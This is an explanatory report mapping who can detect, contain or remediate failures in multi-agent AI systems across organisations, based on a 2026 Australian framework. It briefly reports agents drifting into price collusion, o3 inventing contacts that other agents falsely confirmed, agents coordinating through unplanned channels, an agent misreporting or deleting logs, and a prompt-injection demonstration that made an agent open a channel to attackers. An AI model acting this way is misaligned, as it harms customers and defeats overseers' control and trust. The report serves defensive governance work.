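# Who can act on an AI agent risk: mapping reach, control and gaps across organisations

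## What it means to be able to act on an agent risk

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans how to do a task, acts through tools such as a browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and bargain with suppliers, and some of these agents now deal with other companies' agents. When something goes wrong between two agents, one company may have the records that reveal the problem while another can stop it, and sometimes nobody can repair the damage. Mapping who can act on a risk means working out who could detect, stop or repair a particular failure in a particular deployment, preferably before it happens.

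A fictional bakery chain has a purchasing agent that orders flour from a fictional mill, where a second agent accepts orders and books trucks. The order form has a "deadline" field, and the bakery's agent enters Friday. The bakery uses "deadline" to mean the day by which goods must be in its storeroom, while the mill uses it to mean the day by which they must leave its warehouse. The mill's agent accepts the order, the truck leaves on Friday afternoon for a Monday delivery, and on Saturday the bakery has no flour.

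Neither agent malfunctioned. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes this type of failure as a miscommunication at a handoff between organisations, and classes it as silent because each agent acts on its own interpretation of the same information. Neither company's log alone would have revealed the mismatch, since the bakery's shows an order that the mill accepted for Friday and the mill's shows an order that went out on Friday. Somebody who knew both companies' definitions would have spotted it quickly, but nobody knew both. The mill could have prevented the failure by sending the truck earlier, but it had no reason to. The mill can now rush a delivery and the bakery can buy flour elsewhere, but neither can recover Saturday's lost sales. If the two companies argue over who should pay, each can truthfully claim that its agent did what it was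 supposed to do.

### The parts of the system

An agent plans, acts and observes in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one prompt or a script that calls a language model at a fixed step. Software called the harness runs this loop, turns the model's output into actions, and can make the agent pause for human approval. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools and memory. The distinction between these parts matters for control because a company that rents an agent from a supplier may be able to change the agent's permissions but have no say over the model.

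A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. A link is the channel through which they do this, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that one agent writes and another later reads. Two agents can therefore be in the same system without communicating directly. Every link needs a shared medium, such as a network, a communication protocol, a file system or a marketplace, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. In the flour case, the link is the order message and the substrate is the ordering system that carries it. If a third company runs that system, that company belongs on the map too.

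The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deploying organisation puts the agent into use and sets its goals and permissions. The two are often the same, as at the bakery. But when a bank offers its customers a budgeting agent, the bank is the deploying organisation and each customer is a principal. A counterparty is the other party in an interaction, or that party's agent. The bakery and the mill are each other's counterparties.

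A party's reach is the part of the system that it can observe or change without another party's consent. The bakery's reach covers its own agent, its own logs and the orders it chooses to send. It does not include the mill's systems, however good the relationship between the two companies is, because the mill can still refuse the bakery's requests.

### From risk factor to consequence

Reid and colleagues trace failures along a causal chain. It starts with a risk factor, a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. Here, two companies use one word in two senses, which the framework calls semantic divergence. With a few days' slack in every order, they could trade for months without noticing. The mechanism is the process by which the risk factor leads to a failure. In this case, one agent writes "Friday", the ordering system accepts a valid date,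 and the other agent schedules by its own definition. The result is a failure mode, a specific way the system can fail, which here is the miscommunication. If nobody contains the failure, it leads to a consequence, in this case the empty storeroom.

In practice the chain branches, because one risk factor can contribute to several failure modes and one failure mode can have several causes. Four kinds of measure apply at different points in the chain.

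| Kind of measure | What it does | In the flour case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention control | Removes the risk factor or interrupts the mechanism | The companies agree in writing what "deadline" means |
| Recovery control | Detects a failure under way and limits its consequence | A contract clause settles whose reading of an order counts, so that a dispute does not hold up the next truck |
| Assurance activity | Checks whether the prevention and recovery controls work | The companies run trial orders through both agents |
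| Foundational control | Supplies the identities, logs and shared records that other controls need | Both companies write each order event to one common record |

Enforcing a common message format would not have helped here, even if the ordering system rejected any order whose deadline was not a date. Reid and colleagues concede that such formats leave room for each side to read a different meaning into a field. The four kinds of control also overlap. For example, an organisation can tag every piece of data with its origin so that investigators can later find where a malicious instruction came in. The framework counts this as both a foundational and a recovery control.

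The framework's "recovery" heading in particular covers very different abilities. It includes reading agents' reasoning logs for signs of price-fixing, which only reveals a failure, and a cancellation period in which a company can back out of a bad bargain, which only undoes one. Separating these abilities helps to establish who can act. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which sponsored the framework, provides terms for this in its summary page *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), where it warns that failures become harder to "detect, contain and remediate" as agents move beyond a single organisation.

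Detecting a failure means noticing that it is under way. Containing it means stopping it from spreading, for example by switching off an agent, closing a link or suspending a participant. Remediating it means undoing or repairing its effects, for example by reversing a payment, restoring deleted data or compensating whoever lost out. Different parties may hold each ability. The mill, for example, could contain the flour failure at any moment before Saturday but could not detect it. A failure can also be contained before anyone detects it. For example, a cap on the size of any single order limits the loss from a runaway purchasing agent even if nobody has noticed the problem.

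### Able to act, bound to act, liable afterwards

An organisation with the access and tools to stop a failure does not necessarily have a duty to stop it. That duty has to come from another source, such as a contract, a platform's terms or a statute. Liability concerns who pays or answers for the harm once it has happened, and a court or contract may place it on a party that had neither the ability nor the duty to intervene.

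Reid and colleagues give an example in which the first two do not go together. Several retailers sell the same goods in an online marketplace, and each uses an agent to set prices that maximise its profit margin. Nobody tells the agents to collude, but over many price changes each one adjusts to the pattern that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level. Any retailer could withdraw its agent, but the retailers gain from the higher prices. The customers who pay those prices have no access to the agents. The marketplace operator can compare prices across all the sellers and suspend those whose prices move together. In the example, its terms prohibit collusion and, where the operator has prepared, also oblige sellers to report it and withdraw their agents. Without those terms, everyone would keep the same technical abilities, but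 the sellers would no longer have these contractual duties.

The opposite mismatch, responsibility without ability, is more familiar. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey in which 21% of enterprises could not halt runaway agent spending in real time, though they would presumably still owe the money. This lack of reach arises inside a single company, which can have full authority over an agent and still not have built a way to stop it.

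An agent cannot fill any of these gaps in responsibility. It can carry out a stop command or flag a suspicious order, but dismissal and fines have no effect on it, so the parties on the map are always people and organisations. Reid and colleagues leave it to legal scholars and regulators to work out how the law assigns liability when the party at fault could not have acted.

### Where the framework comes from

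The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and funded the framework as part of its work on emerging AI risks. Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Dustin Venini, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano of Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote it, and the department published it on 10 August 2026. The department calls the framework a world first, but as the sponsor it is not an independent judge. It does not guarantee the framework's accuracy and says that publication does not commit the government to anything.

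The 2026 framework follows an August 2025 report by four of the same five people, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) That report argued that, in governed environments, checking each agent separately is not enough. Some failures require at least two agents, some cannot be traced to any one agent, and an ordinary error by a single agent can grow as others pick it up. The 2026 framework extends this argument to agents that interact across organisational boundaries. It sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share, and identifies who can apply each control.

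The framework is intended for three audiences. Organisations that deploy agents can use it to choose controls and see where their own reach ends. Policymakers get a list of gaps that neither single companies nor voluntary coalitions can close. Researchers and technical standards bodies get a list of the missing methods and infrastructure on which many controls depend.

The framework's lists of risks and controls follow the current evidence and are not presented as complete, so a failure's absence from them does not mean it is unlikely. The framework does not prescribe controls, because the right choice depends on the stakes. A failure rate that a company can tolerate in a scheduling assistant may be unacceptable in a payments system. Nor does it recommend policies. It assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, which excludes dealings between two consumers' personal agents.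 It also excludes cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so in a real market it covers agents that drift into collusion but not a retailer that sets out to cheat.

### How common such systems are

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them into systems deliberately. Coding tools that split a job among several worker agents were an exception. Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and usually worked one at a time, with a router agent passing the whole conversation to a specialist. The acknowledgements list ten people who advised on industry practice, so this is an informed impression, not a systematic survey. Even the framework's more advanced examples tend to have an agent on only one side. For example, Pactum's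 agents negotiate on Walmart's behalf with suppliers whose negotiators are still human.

A larger survey by the consultancy Deloitte found a similar pattern. Of 501 leaders at US organisations surveyed between April and June 2026, 15% reported scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents. Every organisation in the sample was already at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies must be lower. The survey concerned agents used inside a firm, and only a quarter of respondents expected most of their agents to coordinate across their own departments within two years, though 58% expected it within four.

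The evidence that most suggests widespread use across companies concerns Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 so that independently built agents could communicate. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and claims production use in several industries. But a company can support a protocol without using it, or use it only internally. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how the cloud data company Eon adopted A2A to connect agents within its own assistant.

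An agent that offers its services over A2A can publish an "agent card", a small file that lists what the agent can do, at a standard web address. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for these files and found only 310, about one for every 116,000 domains. The method misses agents that business partners connect privately, which may well be the larger group, and nobody seems to have counted those.

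However, companies may not get to choose the pace. Consumers can send an agent to a company's website without a risk committee's approval, and they are starting to do so. Meta's Muse, an assistant that answers email and books travel, passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*. Reid and colleagues already see consumer agents appearing as "users" of services built for people, and note that no company can force a visiting agent to identify itself as an agent. A hotel with a single booking agent on its website, and no plans to connect it to anything, can become part of a multi-agent system when a guest's assistant requests a room.

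## Drawing the system and finding the weakest shared governance

A hotel whose booking agent starts dealing with a guest's assistant cannot tell who could act on a failure between them until it knows which agents are present and which rules bind the parties behind them. Mapping therefore starts with a drawing of the system. Reid and colleagues do not set this out as a checklist, but their definitions lead to a procedure with four steps:

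1. List every agent, with its principal, its deploying organisation and the company that supplies its model.
2. List every link between agents, with the substrate that carries it.
3. Mark which organisational boundary each link crosses, and which agreement, if any, covers the crossing.
4. Find the two interacting agents that have the least governance in common, and classify the whole deployment by that pair.

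Each running copy of an agent needs its own entry, since two copies of the same design hold different information and can behave differently. Some agents can launch others, and the list has to allow for those even if their number isn't known in advance.

Links take more searching. Besides messages and shared files, they include a tool that one agent publishes and another calls, or a price that one agent sets and another reacts to. It helps to ask what any two agents both read, write or use up. For example, a team of agents may share a fixed daily allowance of calls to a paid service. Even if they never message each other, one busy agent can use up the whole allowance.

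Reid and colleagues describe the boundary that a link crosses as the central variable for governance. An organisation fully controls a link between two of its own agents. A contract or a platform's terms can govern a link between two organisations, but a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no rules governing it.

### The three tiers

How much governance the agents share determines the tier. In the summary on the department's website, Reid and colleagues stress that the agents' architecture, task and scale do not affect who can act. A bank with five hundred agents of its own can therefore be in the singular tier, while a florist with one agent on a public website is in the open tier.

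| Tier | What the agents have in common | Basis of trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Provenance | The deploying organisation |
| Federated governance | Their organisations have accepted one shared framework | Mediated | Each organisation for its own agents, plus whoever runs the framework |
| Open environment | No common governing authority | Verified or absent | Each organisation for its own agents, and beyond that only collective action |

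Trust here means one party's stance towards another, and trustworthiness is the property that would justify that stance. Under singular governance, provenance justifies the company's trust in its agents. The company chose the agents, wrote their instructions and set their permissions, so it knows them directly.

Under federated governance, a company usually cannot inspect a counterparty's agent. It relies on an agreement that the agent's owner has accepted, and on shared infrastructure, such as an identity system, that helps enforce it. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

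In an open environment, neither basis is available. Past behaviour is an unreliable guide to a stranger, because a hostile agent can behave well for as long as that helps it. The default is therefore distrust. An organisation can restrict its agent to a few low-risk actions, or it can have the agent look for counterparties that provably follow the same voluntary standards, which is what polycentric governance means here. Little infrastructure exists so far for the polycentric option. There are technical standards for digital credentials, but no widely trusted body issues these credentials to agents.

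### Why the weakest pair decides

Suppose a company runs nine agents and connects them to a tenth run by a stranger. If every agent can affect every other, the system has 45 pairs, and 36 of them are between the company's own agents. The company's stop command reaches only its nine agents, and its logs leave out whatever the tenth did before its message arrived. Once a false statement or hidden instruction from the tenth agent reaches one of the nine, it can travel along any of the 36 internal links. An average across all pairs would hide these gaps because 80% of the pairs are internal.

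A company that treats an open system as internal never looks for the failures that a stranger's agent makes possible. The opposite mistake wastes some money on extra precautions but leaves the internal controls in place, because each tier inherits the risk factors of the tiers before it.

### Who sets the rules, and who wants what

Federated systems range from a pair of business partners to a global marketplace. Reid and colleagues sort them by who sets up the shared framework and whether the participants' interests align.

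| | Interests align | Interests diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants agree the rules among themselves | Contributors' coding agents work on one open-source project under its licence and review process | A buyer's purchasing agent bargains with a supplier's agent under a standing contract |
| One mediating party sets the rules | A company's service agent helps the agents of customers who have accepted its terms | Sellers' pricing agents compete on Amazon's marketplace |

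These distinctions affect who can change the rules and who would want to. Amazon can amend its terms without asking each seller, whereas the buyer and the supplier have to renegotiate. When interests align, participants have a reason to share what they see. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Competing sellers have much less reason to report a pattern that raises all their margins.

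Interests are rarely so easy to sort, however. Reid and colleagues place freight brokers among the systems with aligned interests, and their example is HappyRobot, whose agents negotiate carriers' rates for companies such as DHL and Ryder. The broker and the carrier both want the load delivered, but the carrier earns less when the broker negotiates a lower rate. The framework calls this mixed-motive dynamics, so recording where the parties agree and where they don't would be more accurate than picking one column.

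A platform may also run its own agents, in which case Reid and colleagues treat it as another participant. If a marketplace's owner also sells goods there, the map should list it as both a rule-setter and a competitor.

### An insurer changes tier

A fictional insurer handles small car-damage claims with four agents in a chain. An intake agent reads the customer's documents and produces a structured record with a policy number, an incident date and an amount. A triage agent sorts the claims, an assessment agent decides them and a payment agent pays them. The insurer governs all four, and customers type their claims into a web form. The inventory lists four agents and three links. No link crosses an organisational boundary, so this is singular governance.

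A customer asks an AI browser, a web browser with an agent built in, to file a claim for a dented door. The agent fills in the form, uploads photographs and answers the insurer's follow-up questions. The insurer has not changed its code, but the system now has a fifth agent, whose principal is the customer, and a fourth link, the web form, which crosses the boundary between the insurer and the outside world.

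The new tier depends on what binds the customer. If the customer has logged in and accepted terms that cover the use of agents, the system falls under federated governance, with the insurer setting the rules. It belongs in the open tier if anyone can submit the form without logging in, or if the insurer cannot rely on customers to keep to the terms, so the classification depends partly on predicting how people will behave. The framework uses claims processing as an example at all three tiers, so an insurer cannot classify its system from the name of the task.

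The insurer could build a separate entrance for agents, with a login and its own terms. This would not raise the minimum while the ordinary form stayed open, because an undeclared agent could still use it. Puzzles meant to tell people from machines annoy customers, and capable agents increasingly solve them. Asking customers to upload documents by hand would not remove the link either, because an agent may have written the documents.

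Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a lower tier by choosing to operate there. The insurer chose to take claims through the public web, but it may have done so when only people filled in the form, and the customer made the decision that brought in the fifth agent. The framework lists claims processing among the tasks that suit a locked-down agent with few tools and a narrow goal. Using such an agent would limit what a hostile claim could do, though the system would still be in the open tier.

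### Mistakes in the drawing

The insurer's first classification assumed that every customer was a person. Reid and colleagues warn that this assumption can lead companies to wrongly place a system under singular governance, and companies can make the same mistake with suppliers. HappyRobot's agents still deal largely with human carriers, but a carrier could hand its side of the negotiation to an agent. HappyRobot's tests with people would then be a poor guide to how its own agents behave.

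Some payment systems reveal agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made a purchase. This works only for agents that use the service. For any other public interface, the accurate entry in the inventory is "person or agent, unknown".

Indirect links are easy to miss because they don't involve messages. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital environment. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. An inventory that covered only messages would have missed the file system, through which the false belief spread.

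Agents can also create links that nobody designed. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* points to recent cases in which agents inside frontier laboratories, each meant to work alone, found each other and began to coordinate through whatever was available. A drawing of the system as the laboratories intended it would have shown no links between these agents.

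Another mistake is to treat all of a company's divisions as one authority. Reid and colleagues use "organisation" for any unit of governing authority, whether a whole business, a division or a single team, and they place productivity agents that interact across business units under federated governance. They are less careful in their shorter summary, where they put any system entirely for internal use under singular governance, including a help desk that serves several teams.

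The difference would matter to a bank whose lending and insurance divisions have separate managers, separate logs and a legal duty to keep customer records apart. One test is whether anyone could read both agents' logs and switch both agents off without negotiating. If nobody could, the map should show the divisions as separate organisations.

### Substrate escape

Even an accurate drawing can go out of date while the system is running. Substrate escape occurs when something induces an agent at runtime to act on a channel outside the system its organisation governs. For example, a customer's assistant might send a service agent a web address and suggest continuing there, or propose a different protocol. If the service agent can open new connections, it may comply.

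Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security research group. It used prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent is supposed to treat only as information. The injected text led an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, to set up a new chat connection, and the agent then answered messages from the attackers' bot over Telegram. A company in this position might still believe its system was federated after its agent had started communicating with unknown outside parties.

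The inventory should include the links an agent could open as well as those it uses. A whitelist of approved tools and addresses limits the links an agent could open, as long as the agent treats an address from a counterparty as content and not as a command. Testers can then try to get the agent to go beyond the list, including through combinations of tools that look harmless separately. All the controls that Reid and colleagues list under substrate escape are the deploying organisation's responsibility, so the other participants in a shared environment depend on each member to keep its agents inside that environment.

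### How well the tiers hold up

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the framework as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, and described the tiers without assessing them. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) repeated that description two days after publication. But the framework's text supports some objections.

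The most practical of these is about the vendors that supply the models. When an outside vendor runs an agent or its underlying model, Reid and colleagues count the organisation and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. An organisation that rents every model it uses can therefore fall under singular governance, which they describe as unilateral reach over the whole system. Yet a vendor may be able to replace the model, change its filters or withdraw the service without the organisation's consent. A map that shows only the organisation leaves out a party with considerable power over every agent on it.

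Reid and colleagues partly answer this by saying that singular governance means authority over the system, not carrying out every control directly. They could add that a model and the agent built on it are not two agents, so there is no link between them to classify. And if every vendor counted as a separate organisation, most companies would move into the federated tier, which would no longer distinguish a private help desk from a marketplace. This seems a good defence of the tier, but it doesn't justify leaving the vendor off the map. The inventory therefore has an entry for the model's supplier, whose abilities need checking like anyone else's.

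A single label for the whole deployment can also be too coarse. Suppose the insurer adds a network of repair shops whose agents send quotes under a contract. The deployment now has internal links, federated links to the shops and an open link through the web form, so the minimum rule labels all of it open. That label is a fair warning about what could get in, but it doesn't show that the insurer can still switch off its own payment agent and, if the contract allows, suspend a shop. Labelling each link as well as the whole deployment keeps this information, and fits the importance that Reid and colleagues give to boundaries.

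The label also does not measure the quality of an agreement. The bakery and the mill would count as federated if they traded under a supply contract through a shared ordering system, even if the contract never defined "deadline".

Deciding where the drawing should stop is harder. Suppose, leaving the web form aside, that a repair shop's agent takes part prices from unknown agents on the open web, which can then affect the quotes that reach the insurer. The insurer's dealings with the shop are federated if it counts only its direct links, but open if it follows every chain of influence. Following every chain would also make nearly every system with an internet connection open. Reid and colleagues apply the minimum to agents "in an interaction" but do not say how many links to follow, though they acknowledge in their discussion of testing that the boundaries of a multi-agent system are hard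 to define.

A workable compromise is to follow each chain until it reaches a party that checks what passes through and has agreed to take responsibility for it. If the shop verifies its parts prices and the contract holds it to its quotes, the insurer can stop at the shop. If the shop's agent forwards whatever it receives, the drawing should also include the unknown agents.

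## Testing whether a party can detect, contain or remediate

A finished drawing shows the agents, the links and the agreements that cover them, and the tier narrows down who could apply a control. Neither shows whether a particular party could deal with a particular failure. Under federated governance, for example, "whoever runs the framework" may be a marketplace that can suspend a seller in seconds or an industry body that meets twice a year. To find out, an organisation has to list every party that might be able to act and test what each can do.

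### The parties and their levers

A lever is any means a party has to change what happens, such as a stop command or a payment block. A diagram of agents and the links between them leaves out some parties that have levers, because those parties run no agents. For example, a payment company may be able to block a runaway agent's purchases without knowing that an agent made them.

The table shows common arrangements, but a contract or technical design can change any entry. An affected outsider is someone who is harmed by a failure but has no agreement with any of the organisations involved.

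| Party | Can usually see | Can usually stop | Can usually undo | Usually cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and replies, if it runs the model itself | A customer's access to the model | A faulty model update | See what an agent did with a reply, or control copies that others run |
| Agent supplier | Logs of the agents it hosts, across many customers | Those agents, or one of their features | A faulty agent update | Cancel its customers' contracts or payments |
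| Deploying organisation | Its own agent's instructions, actions and records | Its own agent, permissions and links | Changes to its own records | Read or switch off a counterparty's agent |
| Counterparty | Its own agent and the messages exchanged | Its own agent, and its side of the dealings | Its own half of a transaction | Inspect the other side's instructions |
| Platform operator | Activity of all participants on the platform | An account, a listing or the whole service | Transactions on the platform, if its terms allow | Follow dealings that move elsewhere |
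| Identity registry | Which credentials exist and who holds them | A credential | A mistaken revocation | Stop an agent where nobody checks credentials |
| Payment operator | Amounts, times, payers and payees | A payment or an account | Some payments, for a limited time | Know what a payment was for, or recover money already spent |
| Tool registry | Published tools and their versions | New downloads of a tool | A bad release, by restoring the old one | Remove copies that agents already use |
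| Hosting provider | Computing use and network traffic | A machine or a customer's account | Lost data, if backups exist | Tell a wrong action from a right one |
| Public authority | Complaints, reports and records it can demand | Conduct within its jurisdiction, by order | Some harm, by ordering compensation | Watch live activity or act within minutes |
| Affected outsider | The harm to itself | Its own dealings, if it has any | Very little, short of a legal claim | See the agents or their logs |

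Some parties can intervene more precisely than others. A hosting provider could stop a faulty refund agent by cutting off the retailer's whole account, but that might also take the shop offline. The retailer can switch off the agent alone. A party that can only stop the agent by shutting down other services too will hesitate longer before acting, often with good reason.

Some controls depend on other systems to take effect. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a customer support system that checks permissions when it starts and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over one component can keep using permissions that the system should recheck for every request. Withdrawing a permission in such a system may have no effect until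 the next check.

The list should also name actual companies and teams, since one company can fill several rows and job titles can mislead. Reid and colleagues note that agent suppliers often send engineers to adapt the agent from inside a customer's organisation. If only those engineers know how to shut the agent down, the supplier controls the shutdown in practice, even if the contract gives the customer full control.

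### Five questions

Systems safety is a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) takes four conditions for controlling a process from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process behaves, and a way to observe its current state. A thermostat has all four: a target temperature, a switch for the heating, a built-in assumption that heating warms the room, and a thermometer.

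Three of these conditions apply directly to organisations. A party must receive a signal of the failure (observability), understand the signal (model) and have a working means of intervening (action). It also needs the authority and time to act. A thermostat can turn off the heating without approval, and a room changes temperature slowly enough for it to keep up, but an engineer may need a director's approval to stop an agent that is losing money every second.

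The same five questions apply to all three abilities, but they ask for different things.

| Question | To detect | To contain | To remediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the party receive the signal? | Evidence of the failure reaches it | It learns that the failure is continuing | It learns which actions were wrong |
| Does it understand the signal? | It can tell the failure from normal activity | It knows which agent or link to stop | It knows what the right outcome would have been |
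| Does it hold a working lever? | It can look up records to confirm a suspicion | It can stop or limit the agent, link or account | It can reverse, restore or compensate |
| Does it have the authority? | It may read those records | It may interrupt the service | It may change the records or move the money |
| Can it act in time? | Before the loss becomes intolerable | Before the harm is complete | Before reversal becomes impossible |

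The goal condition belongs in a separate column because it concerns whether a party would act rather than whether it could. A marketplace that earns commission on every sale may be able to suspend a busy seller but still be slow to do so.

The answers can differ, as in the fictional case of a shoe retailer whose refund agent pays customers back when a courier's agent reports a returned parcel. After an outage, the courier's agent resends several thousand old reports with new reference numbers. The refund agent treats each one as a new return and refunds the customer a second time.

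The retailer can see every refund in its records, but each one is matched by a valid-looking report. The courier knows that its agent sent the reports twice, but cannot see the refunds. The payment operator can see two refunds going to the same card, but this could also happen if a customer returned two pairs of shoes. The customers have the clearest evidence, because they know they returned one pair and received the money twice, but they have little reason to complain.

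An organisation can receive a signal without understanding it. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The actions look legitimate because the logs record them under a trusted agent's name. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The Directorate recommends preventing agents from writing to logs and comparing agents' own reports with independent records. The comparison matters because an agent may misreport what it did.

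Having a way to stop an agent is already standard advice. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt agents among the measures organisations might adopt. But the VentureBeat survey on runaway agent spending suggests that many companies lack one that works. The only good evidence that a party can stop an agent is a trial. The retailer can stop the refund agent in a test system, call the payment operator's emergency number on a Sunday, and record how long each takes.

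Authority is easy to overlook inside a single company. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for agents that draft internal reports. One person owns the use case, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists approve its output. None of the four descriptions mentions who may suspend the system. That hardly matters for a drafting tool whose output people check, but it could matter a great deal at the shoe retailer, which would keep losing money while an engineer tried to reach the right manager at two in the morning.

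Stopping an agent can also cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Leveson's work. Analysts using STPA list the commands each controller can give and ask how each command could cause harm, for example if it came too late or at the wrong moment. If the refund agent marks an order as settled before it sends the money, a stop between the two steps would leave the customer unpaid and the order marked as settled. The retailer's containment plan should include a check for half-finished refunds.

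A party can also pass the test by setting an automatic limit, such as a cap on refunds. It needs the authority to set the limit and must understand beforehand what normal activity looks like, but it doesn't need a signal during the incident itself.

Parties can also pass the test together. The courier could tell the retailer about the repeated reports, and the retailer could then stop its agent. The map should record this as "retailer, if the courier reports it", because the retailer cannot make the courier report. An entry of "yes" should mean the party can act alone and has tried it. "With help from" should name the helper, and "untested" is more accurate than "yes" for an action nobody has tried.

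Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that accident models should go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including organisational ones. These entries should do the same. A "no" for the courier under containment means only that the courier cannot stop the refunds, and does not excuse it for sending the reports twice.

### Working out the timing

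The last of the five questions has a numerical answer when a failure consists of many similar actions. The loss before containment, or exposure, is:

**exposure = rate of action × loss per action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)**

Suppose the refund agent makes 30 wrong refunds a minute at $40 each, so the retailer loses $1,200 a minute. An alarm goes off after 18 minutes, the engineer on duty needs 10 minutes to get permission to stop the agent, and the agent stops 2 minutes after that. The total delay is 30 minutes and the exposure is $36,000.

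The calculation shows where an improvement would help most.

| Situation | Refunds a minute | Total delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30 | 30 minutes | $36,000 |
| The stop works instantly | 30 | 28 minutes | $33,600 |
| The engineer needs no permission | 30 | 20 minutes | $24,000 |
| The alarm goes off after 9 minutes | 30 | 21 minutes | $25,200 |
| A cap limits refunds | 5 | 30 minutes | $6,000 |

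A faster stop button is probably the easiest improvement to buy, but it saves only $2,400. Letting the engineer act alone saves $12,000 and requires no new technology. The cap saves $30,000, but it will delay genuine refunds if the shop normally makes more than five a minute.

A cap can also make a failure harder to notice. Suppose the alarm goes off when the day's refunds reach 540, and the retailer has no other refunds that day. Without a cap, the agent reaches 540 in 18 minutes. With a cap of five a minute, it takes 108 minutes, and the later steps bring the delay to two hours. The exposure is then $24,000 rather than $6,000. The retailer can avoid this by having the alarm count every refund the agent attempts, including those the cap holds back.

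Delays grow when one organisation detects a problem and another has the means to stop it. If only the payment operator notices the duplicates, and it takes an extra hour to reach someone at the retailer, that delay alone raises the exposure by $72,000, to $108,000.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate can rise if a failure spreads between agents. If it starts at 30 refunds a minute and doubles every ten minutes, the agents make about 3,030 wrong refunds in half an hour, worth about $121,000. Acting quickly matters more in this case. Halving the delay to 15 minutes reduces the loss to about $32,000, a cut of almost three quarters.

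Remediation has its own deadline. Suppose the payment operator lets the retailer cancel any refund within 20 minutes. If the retailer cancels everything it can as soon as the agent stops, it recovers the last 20 minutes' refunds, worth $24,000, and loses the first $12,000. If it first spends 15 minutes working out which refunds were duplicates, it can cancel only the last 5 minutes' worth and recovers $6,000. Good records of which report triggered which refund would save money by shortening that search, even if they didn't help stop the agent.

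This calculation doesn't help when the harm is immediate. If an agent sends a confidential file to a competitor, a fast response changes little because the first message does all the damage. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend human approval before actions that are hard to reverse. But at 30 refunds a minute and half a minute for each check, the retailer would need 15 reviewers working without a pause. IMDA warns that people who approve agents' actions continuously may tire of alerts or come to trust the system too much. It suggests monitoring how often they overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Approvals given within a second or two probably provide little control.

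Organisations can instead save human attention for actions that need it. In another of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm an error could do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent resolves the 60% of requests that Dayos considers low in severity and fully reversible, such as password resets and access requests. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

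For the fully automated group, a reviewer audits a sample biweekly, so an error that the user doesn't report could last for days. Dayos accepts this because it can correct errors later. That is reasonable for a status inquiry, but less so for access, because whether an action is reversible depends on what other people can do before someone reverses it. If the agent grants access by mistake, the company can withdraw it, but the employee will still know what they read in the meantime. The employee also may not report the error, since they asked for the access.

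### How official guidance divides the duties

Official guidance usually divides duties by role. An organisation can use these roles as a first draft of its map and check whether each party has the abilities its role seems to require. But the roles mostly follow the supply chain, so they fit a company's dealings with a counterparty less well.

Cloud computing set the pattern for dividing security duties with its shared-responsibility model. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software that divides those machines among customers, and each customer protects its own data, accounts and settings. The division depends on what the customer rents. A customer renting a virtual machine installs the operating system's security updates itself, while one renting a finished application leaves this to the provider.

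This arrangement is clear because the layers are stacked and both sides can know in advance which layers each is responsible for. It settles who should fix a weakness in the provider's machines or a customer's weak password. But if the shoe retailer and the courier rented computers from the same provider, all three could meet their responsibilities under this arrangement and the duplicate refunds would still go out.

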